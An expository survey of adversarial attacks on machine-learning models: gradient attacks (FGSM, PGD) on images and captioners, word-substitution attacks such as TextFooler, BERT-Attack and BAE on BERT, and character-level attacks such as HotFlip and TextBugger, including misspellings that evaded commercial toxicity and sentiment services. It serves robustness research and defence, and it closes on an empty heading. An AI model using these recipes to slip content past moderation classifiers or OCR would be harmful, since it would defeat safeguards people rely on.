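# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers, image captioning, visual question answering and OCR

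## What an adversarial example is, and how machines turn images into text

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model make a mistake, while a person still interprets it the same way. The input may be a photograph, a scanned page or a sentence. Most early research dealt with image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Researchers then turned to text classifiers and to systems that produce text from images by captioning a photograph, answering questions about it, or transcribing the print on a page (optical character recognition, OCR).

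Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image-classifying network, labelled correctly, and added to each a faint pattern computed for that photograph. AlexNet labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

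Random noise of that size has almost no effect. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to small images of handwritten digits, enough to make the digits hard for a person to read, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes computed to fool the classifier reduced its accuracy to zero, though they were only about one sixteenth as large. The direction of a change therefore matters far more than its size.

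Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. One review included the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." They replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the network switched to the opposite label. Anyone who compares the two sentences can spot the edit, but the complaint about the film is the same.

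### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the input, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number that is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem as

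$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation (the change to the input) and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker allows. For images $S$ usually holds every $\delta$ that moves no pixel value by more than some $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. This is an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong output. In a targeted attack the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and makes $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ as small as possible.

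The other common form has no fixed budget. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that yields a chosen label, which is hard to find exactly, so they folded the goal and the size of the change into one sum. With the weight $c$ on the loss, as many later attacks have it, the problem reads

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot L(\theta, x+\delta, t),$$

subject to every pixel staying within its valid range. If $c$ is too small, the search settles on a tiny change that fails. A large $c$ makes success likelier and the distortion bigger. The attacker therefore tries several values: Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, raised $c$ tenfold until the attack worked, then searched between the largest value that had failed and the smallest that had succeeded.

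The fixed-budget form measures how often an attack succeeds at a given size of change. The weighted form measures how much change each input needs, so a success rate near 100% means little unless the distortion is also known.

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list three ways to measure the size of a change to an image. The $L_0$ distance counts the altered pixels, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single value. They add that none of these perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

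### Climbing the gradient

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input holds one number per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value goes up. A neural network's weights let an attacker compute all these numbers together, at about the cost of one training step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses only their signs:

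$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

Every pixel value moves by exactly $\epsilon$, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. That is the whole attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes suffice with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average magnitude $m$, changing each value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even if the change to each pixel stays the same. In an invented but plausible example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, every weight has magnitude 0.01, and $\epsilon$ is 8/255. The sum then moves by about 47. If the direction is instead random for each value, the changes mostly cancel and the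 typical shift is about 0.12. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and a single FGSM step fooled the networks they tried.

One big step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
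2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Put any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 120 on the scale from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. The value may then range from 112 to 128. Four steps upward bring it to 128; a fifth would make it 130, and the projection returns it to 128. A pixel that starts at 252 can rise only to 255, since an image holds nothing brighter. (The attack climbs the loss although its name has "descent" in it: it descends the negative of the loss.)

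The number of steps affects the strength of an attack. Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 against a network that they had trained on adversarial examples as a defence. The network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its accuracy was 56.1% after one FGSM step, 50.0% after seven PGD steps and 45.8% after twenty. Accuracy under attack therefore depends on the attack used, and a stronger one may lower it further. Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but added that this does not rule out rare, far worse inputs that gradients fail to reveal.

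### What a pixel budget means

Ordinary image files store each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows each number to change by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the brightness range, and 16/255 allows about 6%. There is no limit on how many pixels can change, and an attack normally changes nearly all of them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) used 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 as their three budgets in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*.

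Much smaller budgets can be enough. Carlini and Wagner made the photograph classifier Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, the smallest change the file format can record. Studies of handwritten digits use budgets of 0.25 or 0.3 of the whole range. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this by arguing that such images contain little besides ink and blank paper, so a person can still read them easily with a good deal of grey added. The same budget would be obvious on a photograph. The exercise stops making sense when the budget exceeds half the range because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker can then turn any image into a uniform grey square.

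Whether a perturbation stays within the budget also depends on whether it is measured before or after the image is saved. A computed perturbation has fractional values, but saving the image converts pixel values to whole numbers and often applies JPEG compression. Sun and colleagues note that this can erase a small perturbation or push some pixels past the stated limit.

### Why the same recipe fails on text

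Words are discrete, unlike pixel values, which are nearly continuous. A text model converts each word into a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and an attacker who has the model's weights can compute the gradient with respect to that vector. But a step along the gradient from the vector for "totally" leads to a point that matches no word. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem and also notes that gradient steps on simpler encodings of text produce invalid characters or nonsense sequences. The attacker therefore has to try substituting real words, using the gradient at most as a guide to which substitutions to try.

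Distance is a problem as well. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) puts it beside the missing gradient: for two images one subtracts the pixels, while for two sentences it is unclear what to subtract. Jin and colleagues replaced the pixel budget with a similarity score. Their adversarial text $X_{adv}$ must satisfy

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(X_{adv}, X) \geq \epsilon,$$

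where $F$ is the classifier and $\mathrm{Sim}$ is a machine's estimate of how close the two texts are in meaning. Here $\epsilon$ is a floor on similarity, whereas in the image formulas it is a ceiling on change.

*Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) observes that text attacks aim to preserve meaning rather than to be invisible. A small edit can easily change the meaning, as Jin and colleagues show with an example from textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running. If the conclusion says "girl" instead of "kid", it no longer follows, so a model that changes its answer is right. The edit has produced a new question rather than an adversarial example. A change of 8/255 to a photograph does not alter what it shows.

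### Four designs

A text classifier splits its input into words or pieces of words, looks up a vector for each, combines the vectors and produces one score per label. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Designs differ mainly in how they combine the vectors. Convolutional networks slide short filters along the word sequence and pool the results into one fixed-length vector. Recurrent networks process the words in order and update a running summary after each one. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, relates every word to every other. An attacker can change only the input text in all of these designs.

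An image captioner of the kind that Chen and colleagues attacked has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a convolutional network that condenses the image into a vector of features. The decoder, a recurrent network, produces the caption one word at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words so far. The log-probability of a whole caption $S$ for an image $I$ is the sum over its words:

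$$\log P(S \mid I) = \sum_{t} \log P(S_t \mid I, S_1, \ldots, S_{t-1}).$$

Though the output is made of discrete words, this sum varies smoothly with the pixels. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore compute the sum's gradient with respect to them, and methods for attacking image classifiers also work here, given a suitable loss. Chen and colleagues altered a photo of a roadside stop sign so that the model captioned it as a brown teddy bear lying on a bed.

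Older, modular OCR systems cut a page into lines and pass each line to a recogniser. Sun and colleagues describe the classic design, CRNN, in which a convolutional network extracts features along the line and a recurrent network turns them into character probabilities at each horizontal position. A decoding rule then merges repeats and drops blanks to produce the text. The training loss, CTC, does not account for which letter sequences are likely in the language, so the probabilities depend mostly on the shapes in the image.

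A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a large language model. The encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and the language model reads these along with the user's written prompt and generates a reply one token (word piece) at a time. Depending on the prompt, the same model can caption a picture, answer a question about it or transcribe it. DeepSeek-OCR, the system that Sun and colleagues attacked, is a specialised example. It uses a single model to convert a full page, including its layout, into text, and it compresses a page worth thousands of text tokens into a few hundred image vectors. An attacker can tamper with the image, the prompt or both.

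### When is a caption wrong?

An image captioner has no fixed list of wrong answers, unlike a ten-way classifier, which has nine for each input. Chen and colleagues considered treating each caption as a separate class but rejected the idea because there could be more classes than training images, and because two differently worded captions may both be correct. A changed caption therefore does not prove that the captioner made an error. In a targeted attack, the experimenter can require an exact sentence or only that certain keywords appear.

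Evaluating untargeted attacks on free text requires a threshold for how much the output must change to count as a success. Sun and colleagues compare the output before and after the attack with the ratio $2M/(|a|+|b|)$, where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two texts and $M$ is the total length of their matching blocks. Identical texts score 1. They counted an attack as successful only if the ratio was 0.05 or below, and none of the nine pages in their pilot scored that low. On a separate demonstration page, the model fell into a loop and the transcript grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, with a ratio of 0.057. The transcript was unusable, but the attack counts as a failure under their rule and would count as a success under a looser threshold.

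Other studies report graded measures. The character error rate is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. BLEU, common in captioning, measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

### What the attacker can access

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can still send inputs to the model and use its outputs. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021), in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, sort these query attacks by the feedback they use. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence in its answer, while decision-based attacks use only the label. Sun and colleagues assume even less informative feedback, from a service that returns a string of text without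 scores.

An attacker can estimate the gradient from queries by nudging each pixel value up and down and recording how the score changes. This takes two queries per value, or over 300,000 for a single step on the 224-by-224 image above. Sun and colleagues instead nudge all pixels together along four random directions, which gives a much rougher estimate but needs only eight queries per step, whatever the size of the image. With one more query to check each step, twenty steps take at most 181 queries per page.

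In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a perturbation on an open surrogate model, without querying the closed target model, then applies it to the target unchanged. This can work because models share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial digits for each of six classifiers and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of classifiers.

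### Counting successes

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 inputs correctly, and an attack makes it mislabel 60 of those 80. Twenty correct answers remain, so accuracy has fallen from 80% to 20%. The attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. It excludes the 20 inputs that the model already got wrong, since the attack had no correct label to change.

Akhtar and colleagues instead define a "fooling rate" as the share of all adversarial images on which the model is wrong. For the same model and attack, the fooling rate is 80% if the attacker perturbs all 100 inputs and the 20 original errors stay errors. Carlini and Wagner make a related point about distortion. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attack that accepts the easiest wrong label needs no change for the fifth of inputs that are already misclassified, which lowers the average distortion.

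Jin and colleagues' figures fit the narrower count. Their attack cut one model's accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 0.3%, and $(89.8 - 0.3)/89.8$ gives the 99.7% success rate they state. The two counts almost agree for a model that is nearly always right, but they differ more as the model's accuracy without an attack falls. Under the broader count, a weak model can show a high fooling rate before anyone has attacked it.

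## Word substitution against BERT, and whether the meaning survives

In 2019, Jin and colleagues built TextFooler, an attack that substitutes words, for example turning "contrived situations" into "engineered circumstances". They used it to test BERT, then the state of the art in text classification, alongside older convolutional and recurrent networks. Their BERT has 110 million weights, and its results under attack are a poor guide to the far larger language models that people use as classifiers today. The argument that followed, about how to tell whether an altered text still means what the original meant, remains more relevant, because a high success rate is hard to interpret without an answer.

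TextFooler is a query attack that relies on the classifier's confidence scores.

### How TextFooler picks its words

TextFooler first measures how much the classifier relies on each word. It deletes the word, queries the classifier with what is left, and records how far the score of the correct label $Y$ has fallen:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}).$$

Here $F_Y(X)$ is the classifier's score for the label $Y$ on the text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If deleting $w$ changes the label to $\bar Y$, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's score, $F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)$, which moves the word up the ranking. It then removes function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would break the grammar.

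The attack works down the ranking and treats each word as follows:

1. Collect up to 50 of the word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. Nearness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The vectors are "counter-fitted", meaning that their makers pulled synonyms together and pushed antonyms apart.
2. Discard every neighbour that is a different part of speech.
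3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence. Discard it if the sentence drifts too far in meaning, as scored by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector.
4. Query the classifier with each sentence that is left. If any of them flips the label, stop and output the one most similar to the original. Otherwise keep the substitution that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word.

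### One review from start to finish

Take the invented review "a charming film with a dull ending". Suppose that a classifier scores it 0.91 for positive, the correct label, and 0.09 for negative. Deleting the words one at a time gives these made-up scores:

| Word deleted | Positive score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| charming | 0.38 | 1.06 |
| ending | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| film | 0.89 | 0.02 |
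| dull | 0.97 | −0.06 |

Removing "charming" flips the label, so the word's importance has two parts, a 0.53 fall in the positive score and a 0.53 rise in the negative score. "Dull" has negative importance because removing it raises the positive score. "A" and "with" are excluded because they are function words.

The attack starts with "charming". Its neighbour "charm" fails the part-of-speech check, and "flirtatious" fails the sentence check. Three candidates remain. The positive score is 0.93 with "delightful", 0.88 with "enchanting" and 0.57 with "quaint". None of them flips the label, so TextFooler keeps "quaint", which gives the lowest score, and moves on to "ending". The score is then 0.54 with "finale", 0.46 with "closing" and 0.35 with "termination". The last two flip the label, and TextFooler chooses "closing" because that sentence is closer to the original.

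The result is "a quaint film with a dull closing", which the classifier labels negative. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the trial substitutions. Readers could disagree about whether "quaint" praises the film as "charming" did, and none of the filters can determine whether it does.

### What the attack did to BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of seven datasets. Five were classification tasks. The other two, SNLI and MultiNLI, test textual entailment. BERT's results were:

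| Dataset | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (sentences from film reviews) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Yelp (customer reviews) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| AG News (four news topics) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
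| Fake News (real or fake articles) | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| SNLI | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| MultiNLI (matched set) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

The older networks did worse than BERT on all five classification tasks. A convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.2% to zero after TextFooler changed 3.5% of the words.

The attack owes much of its success to the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT kept 68.3% accuracy on MR and 80.8% on AG News. BERT coped with most random substitutions but failed on those the attack selected. The altered texts were also fairly specific to the model they were designed to fool. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled the convolutional network.

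A thousand queries per review would be conspicuous and, on a paid service, would cost money. Li and Yang (2022), in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack*, put the price at $0.50 to $1 per adversarial example. They reused the answers from earlier queries, including failed ones, to predict which words were worth attacking. This cut TextFooler's average on IMDB from 1,134 queries to 404, with almost the same classifier accuracy after the attack.

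*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025), a more recent rerun, adds little. It reports a 93.75% success rate for TextFooler against BERT, but its BERT labelled only 48% of sentences correctly before the attack, about what random guessing would achieve with two labels. It also reports that RoBERTa and Flan-T5 resisted every attack, but this is based on only a handful of attempts.

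Jin and colleagues also had two native speakers judge 100 MR sentences altered to fool the recurrent network and 100 SNLI sentences altered to fool BERT. The judges' labels for the original and altered sentences agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. Grammar ratings on a five-point scale fell from 4.22 to 4.01 on MR and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI. The judges also marked each altered sentence as similar to its original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. These scores are good, but the judges saw no reviews altered to fool BERT, which most of the later argument was about. Jin and colleagues themselves list failures, including a sentence about a man with ransom money in which the attack replaced "shows" with "testify".

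### Letting a language model propose the words

TextFooler uses the same list of neighbours for a word wherever it occurs. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list of synonyms for "poor" may include "broke". BAE and a second attack from the same year take candidates from BERT itself, in its original form as a masked language model. This model is trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, so its candidates fit the sentence.

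*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) ranks words much as TextFooler does, but masks each word instead of deleting it. It then feeds the whole unmasked sentence to the masked language model and takes the most probable words at each position as candidates. Leaving the original word visible keeps the candidates closer to it. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", the model might just as easily propose "dog". A single pass produces the candidates for every position. For rare words, which BERT splits into pieces, the attack tries combinations of pieces and keeps the most natural ones.

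BERT-Attack needed fewer word changes and queries than TextFooler. On Yelp, it cut BERT's accuracy from 95.6% to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, with 273 queries per review. Li and colleagues report that TextFooler cut accuracy to 6.6% on the same task by changing 12.8% of the words, with 743 queries per review.

BAE hides a word, or inserts a blank beside it, and has a language model fill the gap. Garg and Ramakrishnan point out that this can reverse the meaning, since "bad" fits the gap in "the food was good" as well as "good" does. They therefore filter candidates by sentence similarity, by part of speech for replacements, and by a list of antonyms in sentiment tasks. Against BERT, replacement alone was usually weaker than TextFooler. On MR, it reduced accuracy to 44.1%, compared with 30.7% for TextFooler. Replacing a word and then inserting another next to it reduced accuracy to 19.2%.

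The proposals read more smoothly than TextFooler's. For "Our server was great and we had perfect service", TextFooler produced "Our server was tremendous and we assumed faultless services", while BAE produced "Our server was decent and we had outstanding service". BAE's sentence is good English, but "decent" is weaker praise than "great". Li and colleagues concede that their candidates are also sometimes antonyms or unrelated words.

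### Asking readers a different question

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to asking judges whether two sentences are "similar", as earlier studies had done, because people tend to say yes when most of the words match, even if the meaning has changed. They instead highlighted the differences and asked judges to rate their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning." They set 4, "agree", as the pass mark. Ten workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, judged each pair.

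The changes TextFooler made to reviews to fool BERT averaged 3.28, while those an older attack, GeneticAttack, made to fool a recurrent network averaged 2.70. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

Some of the substitutions reverse the meaning. In a random sample of ten MR sentences, TextFooler flipped BERT's label on nine. In those nine, it changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", "beautifully articulated" to "terribly jointed", and a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. A careful reader might well change the label on these sentences too.

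Morris and colleagues then kept the search the same but tightened the filters until readers on average agreed that the meaning survived. They raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9, from the 0.5 they give for TextFooler (Jin and colleagues' own paper gives 0.7). They also required a sentence similarity of 0.98, measured with a different encoder, and added the grammar checker.

| Dataset | Success with TextFooler's filters | Success with the strict filters |
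|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the word-similarity threshold. With only the other two filters in place, success on IMDB went back up to 87.1%. In the sample of ten, only one attack still worked.

Loose filters also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler's apparent lead came from its looser filters. When Morris and colleagues applied the same filters to both search methods, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, 95.0% against 91.1% on MR, although it used about 40 times as many queries.

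Readers can often tell that a text has been altered. Workers shown a shuffled mix of original and altered MR sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports a larger survey, with 378 participants, nine attacks and over 3,000 texts. Participants flagged 60.3% of the adversarial texts as altered by a computer. Detection is a problem for an attack that has to get past a human reader, such as a fake review, but hardly matters where only the classifier reads the text.

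### From single words to whole attacks

In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) made the harshest estimate, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They examined TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS (which takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet), all against BERT on AG News and Yelp.

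Hauser and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether replacement words preserved the meaning. For each attack, workers saw 100 pairs of original and replacement words without context and another 100 pairs within an 11-word window with the change highlighted, but never a whole altered text. In a first trial, many workers agreed that "good" could be swapped for "bad", apparently because both fit the same sentence. The researchers then added an explanation and control pairs, and rejected workers who gave strange answers to the controls.

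| Attack | Average rating in context (1–7) | Changes rated above 5, "somewhat agree" |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% |

The two attacks that use a language model came last. A word can fit its context perfectly and still differ in meaning from the word it replaces, and BAE did not prevent this even with a high sentence-similarity threshold, set at 0.936 in this experiment.

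Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if every substitution in it was valid. If $q$ is the share of valid substitutions and $p(i)$ the share of attacks that change $i$ words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i.$$

With TextFooler's $q$ of 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% for two words and 1.4% for three. Averaged over all attacks, the estimated chance is around 4% for TextFooler, slightly less for PWWS, below 2% for BERT-Attack and about 1% for BAE.

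The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge they are not. They argue that the true share is probably lower, since a reader who sees several changes at once is less likely to accept the text. But the formula could also underestimate the share. Suppose every attack changed three words, and a quarter of the texts had only good substitutions while the rest had none. A quarter of the attacks would be valid, but the formula would give less than 2%. The whole passages that Morris and colleagues tested averaged slightly above the midpoint of their scale, which seems high if the share of valid attacks is as low as 4%, although we can't tell from an average how many passages reached "agree".

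Other findings in the same paper do not depend on this formula. TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version instead of the original, so a text can change greatly through small steps that each pass the check. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare each version with the original, at the same thresholds, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. The replacement words were also rare. The median word TextFooler removed from AG News texts occurred 736 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted occurred 18 times. Part of the attack's success therefore came from words that seldom appeared in the data used to train BERT for the task.

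Chiang and Lee (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* by examining how the attacks generate candidate words. Four common substitution methods produced many words that were ungrammatical or changed the meaning, and the usual automatic filters were very poor at catching them.

### Same meaning or same label

A word substitution can change some of a sentence's meaning without changing its correct label. Replacing "great" with "decent" in "our server was great" weakens the praise, but the sentence is still positive. If BERT classified it as a complaint, that would be a mistake, even though Hauser and colleagues' raters would be right to mark the substitution down.

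For a classifier, the more direct test is to show people the altered texts and ask for the label. Garg and Ramakrishnan did this with three annotators and 100 samples from each of three review datasets. The annotators identified the intended sentiment in 90% to 96% of the original texts, 79% to 83% of those altered by TextFooler and 84% to 85% of those altered by BAE's word replacements. BERT had misclassified all the altered texts, since the study used only successful attacks. For TextFooler, the drop of 7 to 17 points from the originals is a rough measure of how often the attack had changed or obscured the opinion.

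Substituting a word is more likely to change the correct label in entailment than in sentiment classification, as the change from "kid" to "girl" illustrated. On MultiNLI, Li and colleagues' judges correctly labelled 90% of the original pairs and 70% of the pairs altered by BERT-Attack. On IMDB, the figures were 91% and 85%.

The human studies by the attacks' inventors are small, but they support the limited claim that BERT often failed on reviews whose sentiment people could still recognise. They do not support the stronger claim that the attacks produce paraphrases, and Morris, Hauser and their colleagues provide much better evidence on that point. A 90% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how BERT handles rewordings that readers would accept as equivalent.

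Under the strict filters, the attack still fooled BERT on 5% to 15% of the texts it tried. In one case, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" flipped BERT's label from negative to positive. The success rates may be too low, since Hauser and colleagues found that thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.98 reject many substitutions that their raters accepted.

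### Two countermeasures

Hauser and colleagues also tried to make BERT withstand the attacks, in two steps. The first is data augmentation during training. For each batch of texts, they use the gradient to find the most important words, up to 40% of the text. They replace each one with a random neighbour from the counter-fitted word table, favouring more distant neighbours because attacks do too, and add the altered copies to the batch with their original labels. Training this way took five and a half hours on AG News. Adversarial training, which runs real attacks throughout and trains on the results, took 160 hours. It gave better protection on AG News but worse on Yelp, where they stopped it early.

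The second step, post-processing, happens at prediction time. The system makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy with random neighbours (except function words), adds up BERT's scores over the copies and outputs the label with the highest total. An adversarial text depends on a combination of a few carefully chosen words, which random swaps tend to break.

| Attack | Dataset | Success against ordinary BERT | With augmentation | With both steps |
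|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | AG News | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| TextFooler | Yelp | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |
| PWWS, restricted | AG News | 16.4% | 10.7% | 2.6% |
| PWWS, restricted | Yelp | 33.3% | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| BERT-Attack, restricted | AG News | 20.7% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| BERT-Attack, restricted | Yelp | 49.5% | 16.5% | 4.9% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point on both datasets. Without the augmented training, however, post-processing lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered AG News texts from 94.6% to 87.9%.

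"Restricted" means that Hauser and colleagues allowed only replacements with a word similarity of at least 0.5, a limit TextFooler already had. Even without a defence, this limit cut BERT-Attack's success rate on AG News from 79.4% to 20.7%. The rates below 5% therefore apply to attacks that keep to this limit, and the defence draws its random words from the same range.

A larger gap is that Hauser and colleagues did not run the attacks against the complete system. They attacked BERT without the second step, then counted how many of the finished adversarial texts still fooled the classifier after the random swaps. A real attacker would query the complete system and keep searching until a text got through. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this. They expected the search to remain difficult, because an attacker could rely less on the scores to find the right words, but did not test this.

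## Character changes and full rewriting against text classifiers

Word substitution leaves spelling and sentence structure unchanged. Some attacks make smaller edits, such as changing one letter or inserting an invisible character, while others use a language model to rewrite the whole text. Small edits raise few doubts about whether the meaning has changed, but typos have become much less effective against large language models. Rewriting fools those models far more often, though whether it preserves the meaning is again disputed.

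### Swapping one letter

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient only as a guide to which letters to swap. They attacked a classifier that processes text letter by letter, and they had its weights. Such a classifier represents each position as a list with one entry per character of the alphabet: 1 for the character that is there and 0 for all others. Swapping character $a$ for character $b$ at position $i$ lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. If $L$ is the loss and $x_i^{(a)}$ the entry for $a$ at position $i$, the first-order estimate of the change in the loss is

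$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One backward pass through the network gives every derivative this formula needs. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, that covers 13,800 possible swaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the last letter of "mood" the derivative is 0.2 for "d" and 1.5 for "P". The predicted rise in the loss from replacing "d" with "P" is then 1.3. This estimate can be wrong because derivatives are reliable only for small changes, and replacing a character is a large one.

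To make several changes, HotFlip keeps the few most promising altered texts after each swap and extends each of them. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since all the later letters move by one place.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested character changes on AG News. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about the hundredth birthday of the Soweto township made the classifier switch its label from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. On average, the attack needed to change about 4% of the characters. The edits barely affected human readers, who labelled 87.5% of the original stories correctly and 85.7% of the altered ones.

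### Misspellings that commercial services missed

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) designed *TextBugger* to work with or without the weights, and tried it on commercial services for sentiment analysis and for detecting toxic comments. In the black-box version the attacker first queries the service with single sentences to find the important ones, then ranks the words in them by deletion, much as TextFooler does. TextBugger tries five edits on each word and keeps the most damaging:

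- put a space inside the word;
- delete a letter;
- swap two neighbouring letters;
- replace a letter with one that looks similar or sits next to it on the keyboard;
- replace the whole word with a close neighbour in a table of word vectors.

The first four exploit a fixed vocabulary. A classifier that looks up whole words has no entry for "terrib1e", so it treats the word as unknown. It therefore misses the strongest word in the review, which a person can still read almost as quickly as before. Against Amazon's sentiment service, TextBugger succeeded on every IMDB review in the test, taking 4.61 seconds per review. Human readers correctly recognised 94.9% of the altered texts.

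### The same text on the screen, different codes underneath

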